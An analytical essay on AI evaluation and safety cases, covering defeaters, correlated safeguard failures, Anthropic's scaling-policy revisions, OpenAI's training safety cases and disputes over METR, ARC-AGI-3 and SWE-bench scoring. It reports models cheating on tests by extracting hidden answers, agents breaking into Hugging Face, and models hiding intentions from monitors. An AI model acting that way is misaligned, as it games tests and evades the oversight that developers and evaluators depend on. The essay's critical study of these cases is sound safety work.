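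Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with malicious software, and switches it on for every user at once. Over the next six months, reports of attacks involving the model fall by 40 per cent. An evaluator using Mayne's method would work roughly as follows.

1. State the causal story. The filter blocks the requests, attackers fail to get round it, and some of them give up. The evaluator also writes down what each link assumes.
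2. Gather evidence for each link. The filter's records show how many requests it blocked, and red teamers can report how often they got past it.
3. Test rival explanations. If attackers moved to another company's model, that company should have seen a rise. If the team that counts reports lost staff, reports of unrelated abuse should have fallen too.
4. Revise the story. If reports of unrelated abuse fell by 30 per cent, the short-staffed team probably explains most of the change. That leaves a fall of about 14 per cent (from 70 to 60) for the filter and everything else to explain. The evaluator then looks for more evidence on the weakest link.

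Mayne accepted a claim of contribution if the story was plausible, staff had carried out the activities, the evidence supported the links, and the evaluator had allowed for other influences. The method doesn't measure the size of the effect precisely, and it can rule out only the rival explanations that somebody thought of. It is still much better than simply crediting the filter with the 40 per cent fall. Mayne's causal story is much like Wholey's logic model, used to outline an argument about whether a programme worked.

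A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an argument about events that haven't happened yet.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

Safety cases make arguments of that kind. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace them to safety-critical industries.

An engineer begins by defining the context. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) describes drawing a boundary around the parts that count as the system, usually those the designer controls, and stating the conditions in which people will use it. For the refund agent, the boundary might include the model, the payment software and the staff who watch them, but not customers' email accounts. Nobody deals with some of the risks if the boundary is too narrow, and the bank has to answer for risks it can't control if the boundary is too wide.

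Whoever writes the case then states a top claim, divides it into sub-claims, and gives evidence for each. The top claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe to issue refunds of up to £50 without a person's approval. This table shows part of an invented case.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays only the account's owner | 2,000 test requests, 300 of them from testers posing as thieves | Real thieves may know tricks that the testers didn't try |
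| Staff can stop the agent before losses reach £5,000 | Two drills, in which staff stopped it within ten minutes | Both drills took place on weekday mornings |
| The bank is using the version it tested | A record of the installed version | The supplier may update the model without telling the bank |

Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters. A defeater can concern the claim itself (a thief has already received a refund), the evidence (the record of the drills is wrong), or the inference from the evidence to the claim (the drills were accurate but don't apply to a Sunday night). The author can answer a doubt with more evidence, change the system, or narrow the claim, for instance by letting the agent work only on weekdays. The author can also leave the doubt open if they state it plainly in the case. This work begins at the start of development, and Long says it continues until the owner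 retires the system.

Frontier AI makes each part harder. Long points out that safety engineers usually focus on intended use rather than on people trying to cause harm, but deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about frontier models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. The evidence can also come from the system under examination. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that future AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so reviewers would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated it.

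### Three safeguards that fail together

Writing out the argument can expose an assumption that changes the answer. Suppose the bank relies on three safeguards against theft. The agent checks the customer's identity, a filter looks for suspicious requests, and a monitor alerts staff to unusual payments. Each fails in 10 per cent of attempted thefts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

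0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that in 5 per cent of attempts the thief has already taken over the customer's email account, and that all three safeguards trust messages from it. In those cases they all fail. In the other 95 per cent they fail independently, as before. The chance that a theft succeeds is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1 per cent.

That is about 51 times the first figure. Each safeguard would now fail 14.5 per cent of the time overall, rather than 10, but even if the 10 per cent already includes the stolen accounts, the chance that all three fail is still about 5.0 per cent.

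Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely help, since it would rely on the same email account. The bank would do better to confirm refunds by another route, which means addressing something its case had left outside the boundary. To show directly that all three safeguards fail together in no more than 0.1 per cent of attempts, its testers would need about 3,000 realistic attempts, none of which succeeds.

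OpenAI relies on several layers of protection for its models and argues in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that if one layer fails, others help to prevent or limit the harm. But several layers could fail for the same reason, such as a model concealing its intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors detect a model's plan to cheat more easily when the model writes the plan down in its reasoning. A model that hid its intentions might pass behavioural tests and also get past the monitor, so a case that multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the chance of both failing.

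### How developers use the form in 2026

Anthropic makes its argument in Risk Reports, which it introduced in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that pre-set capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its policy now focuses on the argument a developer should be able to make, rather than listing the controls future models will need.

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. It describes the specific ways the models could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence about what they can do and how they behave, and the safeguards. Anthropic estimates the risk that remains from each threat after the safeguards, then gives an overall assessment and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It also has to report any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described in its previous report.

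Anthropic promises a new report every three to six months. When it releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes an account of how that model changes the analysis. This is sensible for a company that can release two models two months apart, although the main argument may be some months old when readers need it.

The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader couldn't properly judge the conclusions from it. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Such a doubling in pace is hard to measure, so the requirement for outside review depends on one of the least certain judgements in the policy. In February, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review and that it was already running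 pilots.

OpenAI has applied the idea to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, so it may use tools and take actions long before its release. The danger became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

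On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but the proposal does not yet require one. OpenAI called a full case an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

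The accompanying guidelines suggest what the evidence might look like. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run), and keep unalterable records of the agents' actions. A live monitor would be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

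By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. On 16 November, the company had signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. For example, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

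Apollo Research, another of the four, has a task that resembles part of a safety case. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, it will assess four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers:

- training did not give models a reason to do so
- demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them
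- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are less independent than they look. If a model could hide its reasoning, clean test results and a clean record of internal use would both be weaker evidence that it had never attempted anything. Apollo should settle the claim about detection before giving much weight to the claims about tests and internal use.

### Who checks the argument

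The person who writes a safety case usually wants it to succeed. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some thirty years. Haddon-Cave also criticised the work of the independent adviser, QinetiQ.

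Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod case shows that it works only if the reviewer examines the evidence and has reasons to be frank. Anthropic's rules partly address this. A reviewer must understand how AI tests can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and not depend entirely on AI companies for its income. It may publish its disagreements and object to redactions. But Anthropic decides whether the conditions for a compulsory review are met. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy also approve the report before the reviewer receives it, and the reviewer then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the review before the report goes to its board, which would be an improvement.

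Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

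A fluent argument can also hide thin evidence. In the bank's table, two weekday drills take up as much space as 2,000 test requests, and a tired reader may give them equal weight. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, sees a more basic problem, which is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover argues that authors and auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements and, under pressure to keep going, approve dangerous models, so companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

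When evidence is limited, a written counter-argument can help. A second team uses the same evidence to write the strongest case that the system is unsafe, and the author has to answer it point by point. Anthropic has adopted parts of this by having separate internal reviewers look for gaps and by promising to investigate the case for risk. Publishing the two arguments side by side, with sensitive details removed, would be more useful because readers could see which doubts the author had failed to answer.

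This doesn't fully answer Westover. If nobody can make a good case for a dangerous model, an honest reviewer should reject every case, and the developer would have to stop. Westover expects the pressure to be too strong for that. This prediction is plausible where the developer chooses the reviewer, but it is more about reviewers' independence and authority than an objection to writing arguments down.

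Westover also objects that blocking dangerous releases may come too late and would not stop someone from stealing a model before release. OpenAI's proposal partly answers the objection about timing because it applies during training. A safety case can cover theft, as Anthropic's Risk Reports do, if its scope includes the company's own security. Westover also worries that companies might run fewer risky tests if bad results could halt their work, which is harder to dismiss. As a stopgap, Westover suggests blunter rules, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. This rule would not require anyone to judge whether a particular model was safe, but it would also hold back harmless models.

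The word "acceptable" is also hard to define. Long reports the standard definition, in which a system is acceptably safe if using it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of harm, but this leaves "unacceptable" undefined. Ziosi and colleagues describe established risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compares the risk with them. Anthropic instead explains in each report why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high, it may also argue that its own models add relatively little. In that case, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. Readers can inspect the reasoning, but the company is weighing the benefits of its own product.

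A more specific top claim would help. If thieves make 1,000 attempts a month on the bank and 5.1 per cent succeed, it loses about £2,550, which it might well accept. The same failure rate would be alarming if the attempts were requests for help with a biological weapon. If the top claim is only that the system is "acceptably safe", its author can defend 5.1 per cent in either case after seeing the result. Claiming in advance that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 will succeed would force the author to admit that 5.1 per cent defeats the case.

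## Can disputed criteria be settled before results are in?

People can hold someone to the claim that fewer than one attempted theft in 1,000 will succeed only if they agree on what counts as success. If a thief obtains a refund and the bank recovers it the next morning, the bank may call that a failed theft, but the customer whose account was frozen overnight may disagree.

Wholey's followers would settle disputed criteria before testing. Their best argument is that people who have seen the scores know which criteria favour them, so a later agreement is harder to reach and to trust.

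Others would keep the disagreement and report it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin for the view that genuine conflicts of value should be kept visible. The paper is about how chatbots should handle disagreement with users, but its argument also applies to evaluators who average conflicting criteria into one score. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that many AI benchmarks from about 2018 to 2023 looked neutral but were built on views of what a model ought to say. If so, early agreement on criteria may only mean that one party's view prevailed before the others noticed.

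In three disputes from 2026, the criterion largely decided the result.

### Runs in which the model cheated

A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50 per cent. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

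GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. An invented example shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator drops the four runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The estimated task length rises with the success rate.

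Before the results came in, METR already had a rule to count cheating as failure. It still published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. METR seems to have decided to show the alternatives in response to the results.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company that wants working software, since a stolen answer is no use to it. Someone worried about what a model might do to reach a goal would also want to know about the exploits. But finding an answer key doesn't show that a model could do 270 hours of skilled work. Even without cheating, the time-horizon measure is easy to misread. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the main researchers behind METR's original time-horizon study warned that an AI's time horizon is not the length of time it can work independently.

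Even with a rule set in advance, METR had to judge which runs involved cheating. It also thought that the wording of prompts and task instructions could affect how often models cheat. METR based its overall view that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions at their request.

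### Whether a model's memory belongs to the model

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the model took and squaring the result. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent for that level, instead of the 50 per cent it would get without squaring.

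*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published before any model had scored 1 per cent, explains why the foundation chose the squaring and a second rule, which bars harnesses from official scoring. The foundation wanted to measure a model's general intelligence, not the ingenuity of whoever built the harness. In its trials, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

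Some software still has to connect a model to a game. In July, OpenAI objected to the official version in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material, as it does in its own products. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

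François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He saw "a potential parity issue" if providers used different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

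OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward its own notes. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's memory features, the best score was 99.9 per cent. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score with the Standard harness.

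ARC Prize published both results and promised to keep doing so, on the grounds that they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it.

The order of events is less clear than in METR's case. ARC Prize set its no-harness rule in advance, then relaxed it after OpenAI complained about a poor score. Chollet had accepted general memory settings before Astra's results came out, but ARC Prize's testing policy doesn't give a date for the second harness, so it is unclear whether ARC Prize decided to report both before the results. The original rule was also broader than the reasons for it, which mostly concerned harnesses built for the benchmark rather than memory settings that a company offers to every customer.

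Publishing both scores didn't prevent misleading comparisons. OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9 per cent figure. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, was still very large.

### Tests that reject correct answers

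SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix reported problems in open-source software, using tests that the model can't see to check each repair. OpenAI examined the remaining failures after the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

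They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the problem using any other function name would fail.

That percentage is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, a model that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, not far above the record at the time. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included information about a later release of the software. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

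OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated process supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and that human reviewers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

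Faulty tasks could raise scores as well as lower them. The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, or about 587. If the human reviewers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs, and in other cases a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

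The criterion, passing all the hidden tests, existed before the results, but OpenAI challenged it afterwards. This was reasonable, since examiners should correct mistakes in an answer key. They would normally then re-mark everyone's papers, but OpenAI did not publish scores recalculated without the faulty tasks, so readers can't tell whether the faults changed the ranking of models. The first audit also looked only at problems that a model often failed, which is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong answers.

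### Disputes over definitions, facts and values

Reporting results under every rule works best when people disagree about a definition, such as whether a model's memory settings count as part of the model. A software company that will use those settings can read the 99.9 per cent figure, and a researcher comparing providers can read the 62.7 per cent figure, without either having to persuade the other.

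Evaluators can't always report results under every disputed rule. Each rule needs enough data, and when METR discarded the cheating runs, it had none left for several of its most informative long tasks. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from eight with three yes-or-no choices to 1,024 with ten. Evaluators should show the choices that change the conclusion and put the rest in an appendix.

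Disputes about facts, such as whether a hidden test rejects a correct repair, need investigation. Scoring models with and without the suspect tasks doesn't settle the dispute, but it does show whether the answer matters. If the ranking is the same either way, there is no need for six engineers to examine each task before it is used. The facts may also be hard to establish. OpenAI's human reviewers agreed with its automated process about the type of fault in 74 per cent of cases.

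Parties can also agree on definitions and facts but disagree about how much each value should count. Reporting every result can help them see where that disagreement matters, but it can't settle which value should count for more.

The dispute over cheating involves questions of fact, definition and value. The factual question is whether GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a bug in a particular run. The definitional question is whether that run counts as a success. The value question is how far a buyer should mark down a capable model for cheating.

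### A worked example of weighting

Suppose two models have these invented scores out of 100, with higher scores better on both measures. Model A scores 80 on usefulness and 60 on avoiding harm. Model B scores 65 and 80. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to usefulness, their totals are

A = 80*w* + 60(1 − *w*)

B = 65*w* + 80(1 − *w*).

System A leads by 15 points on usefulness and trails by 20 on avoiding harm. If usefulness has weight *w* and avoiding harm has weight 1 − *w*, A ranks first only if 15*w* is greater than 20(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be more than four sevenths (about 57 per cent).

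| Weight on usefulness | Model A | Model B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68 | 74 | B |
| 50% | 70 | 72.5 | B |
| 60% | 72 | 71 | A |
| 70% | 74 | 69.5 | A |

The parties may not need to agree on a weight. If one wants to give usefulness 40 per cent of the weight and another wants 55, both should choose B. If one wants 50 and the other 70, they will choose different models, and more testing of the same kind could resolve that only if it changed the scores. A third model that scored 70 and 50 would be worse than A on both measures, so everyone could reject it without discussing weights.

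The calculation assumes that a point on one scale is comparable with a point on the other. If the evaluator stretched the harm scale so that the same two models were 40 points apart, usefulness would need more than 40/55 of the weight, or about 73 per cent, for A to score higher overall, even though the models had not changed. The calculation also lets usefulness make up for harm, which some people would reject. A regulator who required at least 70 on avoiding harm would rule out A however useful it was.

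*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, again from Berlin. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, in which case there is no correct weight to find. The paper, which is about building values into AI systems, argues that a system that has to pick one option either applies a weighting without disclosing it, breaks the tie arbitrarily or asks a person every time. Asking a person is impractical for a system that makes thousands of choices a day, but practical for a ministry choosing between A and B once a year. The minister can decide without believing in weights, and can still use the four-sevenths figure to see how her choice would look to someone who does.

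Weights for disputed criteria are worth settling before the scores arrive, at least as a range. A vendor that proposes weights favouring its own model after seeing the scores may be sincere, but others have little reason to believe it.

### What the government institutes agreed

Government AI institutes have reached some agreement about procedure. The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the network's 2025 discussions in San Diego.

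Members agreed that evaluators need to state their objective before they develop or run a test. Evaluators should then set up the test to suit that objective, which may be to find a model's best performance or its likely performance in ordinary use. Reports should give enough detail for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. Members also wanted evaluators to check quality, for example by reading transcripts, estimating uncertainty, using realistic test conditions, and considering different languages and cultures.

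They left five questions open:

- whether evaluations should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm
- what to prioritise when money, staff and time are short
- how much to publish about methods that could help others reproduce dangerous capabilities
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems and not only models.

The dispute between ARC Prize and OpenAI raised the last question, and the consensus doesn't settle it because the Standard harness and the adapter each suit a clear objective. The members also didn't say who chooses the objective when the parties want different ones, so an evaluator could follow every agreed point and still use a criterion the public would reject.

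Public reporting falls short of even this procedural agreement. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of the model, benchmark and metric combinations they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and that 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. A reader who sees two different scores often can't tell whether the evaluators used different rules.

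### What evidence would settle the question

The three disputes are well known because the criterion mattered so much, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does. They do suggest that evaluators can settle some rules early, as METR did when it decided how to treat cheating before testing GPT-5.6 Sol. But the problems with ARC Prize's rule and the SWE-bench tests became clear only after people had looked closely at how models performed, and more discussion beforehand might not have revealed them.

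A register of planned evaluations would provide better evidence. Evaluators would file dated criteria before testing and record every later change with the reason for it. After a few hundred entries, researchers could count how many criteria stayed the same and how many changes favoured whoever had asked for them. These counts would be more informative if the register included abandoned tests.

An experiment could test whether agreeing on criteria early changes how people respond to a result. Researchers could take transcripts from a finished evaluation and recruit panels of developers, regulators and users who had not seen the scores. Half the panels, chosen at random, would agree on criteria before seeing the results. The rest would see the results scored under several rules, without agreeing on any beforehand. Wholey's followers should expect the first group to accept unwelcome findings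 more often. If that group disputed the criteria afterwards as often as the others did, the time spent on agreement would be hard to justify, and evaluators would do better to spend it checking their tests for faults.

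## Can thresholds set in advance be both meaningful and achievable?

A capability threshold sets a criterion and what the developer must do if a model meets it. It is harder to agree on early than a scoring rule, because the developer also has to promise burdensome measures in case the result is bad. A threshold is meaningful if crossing it reflects a real increase in danger and the promised safeguards would contain that danger. It is achievable if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it and can have the safeguards ready in time.

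Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record of trying to set thresholds that are both meaningful and achievable. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other companies later adopted similar ones.

### The policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models could do little except chat. If a model reached a stated level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it was hard to know what models several generations away would need. Anthropic hoped that the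 thresholds would make its own staff build safeguards sooner, and that reaching one would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Some of the details caused trouble within a year. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, and that its tests in one subject were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It began tracking the elicitation gaps but dealt with the other two problems by changing the policy. For example, it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was well short of each threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve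 them beforehand. These changes were sensible, since a rushed test is worth little, but they made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept to its policy.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Earlier that month, the company had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, and that a shared trick was more likely to cause this than an employee stealing the model.

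### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic introduced the safeguards before anyone had shown that they were necessary. By 2025, its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

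Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent these policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the 2026 rewrite. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that more than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for worldwide action to succeed.

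Anthropic's threshold was meant both to trigger safeguards and to persuade others to act, and these purposes need different amounts of evidence. A company can add a safeguard as a precaution if it is unable to rule the danger out, but to persuade a sceptical government or a competitor, it has to show that the danger is real. The threshold worked reasonably well for triggering safeguards. It failed as a means of persuasion, and the company concedes that its own uncertainty made a weak case for action by others.

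### Requirements that one company could not meet

The next levels up were harder to meet. Anthropic illustrates this with a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's top standard, Security Level 5, is meant to stop the most capable state institutions from stealing a model. RAND describes this as "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community.

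This quotation supports less than it seems to. Anthropic had never fully defined its higher levels, and Williams and Freund equate its old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's Security Level 4, one level below the one described as impossible. Karnofsky makes the stronger argument. He says staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached certain thresholds, which the company's leaders thought could plausibly happen within two years. He saw no way to have that protection in time except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

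"Unachievable" therefore partly means unachievable at the speed Anthropic wants to work. Karnofsky acknowledges that the necessary measures seem incompatible, in the near term, with being a "high-velocity AI development company". He argues against slowing down because competitors would carry on. He thinks some would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and the public would see it as a false alarm.

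### What happened to the pledge to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic publicly committed to building and releasing potentially catastrophic models only if its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready, but the commitment always included an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

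Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it matches them.

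Neither promise covers the situation that most worries people, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise to match the others. Williams and Freund say the change reverses the starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if competitors did not keep up, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead.

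In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy added a statement that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The statement does not commit the company to pausing, so outsiders cannot hold it to doing so.

### The price of declaring a threshold crossed

One argument for the rewrite was that the old policy discouraged honest risk assessment. Williams and Freund report this argument, and Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, describes the problem from experience. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at great cost and, in Karnofsky's opinion, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is more credible because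 it is awkward for his employer, but it also supports the change he wanted.

A simple calculation shows how the pressure works. Suppose that staff put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at *p*. If it has, and the company carries on as before, the company expects to lose *L*. Declaring the threshold crossed costs *C* and prevents that loss. A company that considers nothing else will make the declaration only if

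*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If the loss *L* is £100 million and the required safeguards cost £5 million, the company should declare the threshold crossed once the probability *p* exceeds 5 per cent. If the policy instead requires a pause that costs £60 million, the company will wait until *p* exceeds 60 per cent. If ambiguous tests leave every estimate of *p* between 10 and 50 per cent, the company will always adopt the safeguards and never pause, even if everyone reports the test results honestly.

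A higher threshold should also mark a greater danger. If *L* were £1 billion, a £60 million pause would be worthwhile at any probability above 6 per cent. But a company that counts only its own losses may use a figure for *L* that rises much less from one threshold to the next.

There are ways to reduce the pressure without abandoning thresholds. An outside body could decide whether a model has crossed one. A developer could also split a threshold that carries a heavy burden into several steps, so that no single finding imposes so much of it. Anthropic mentions this possibility for its threshold on automated research, saying that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards.

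Critics were harsher, concluding that Anthropic dropped its commitments when they began to constrain it. The timing gives them some support. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, about the pace of AI progress.

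However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold, so removing the threshold did not spare the company all of the work. It also kept all its existing safeguards. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and argues that abandoning the commitments at the last possible moment would have set a worse example. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. The critics are right that the commitments were about to become burdensome, since Karnofsky says so too. It doesn't follow that the company made them in bad faith, but withdrawing them before they became burdensome will do little to reassure anyone about its next commitments.

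### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

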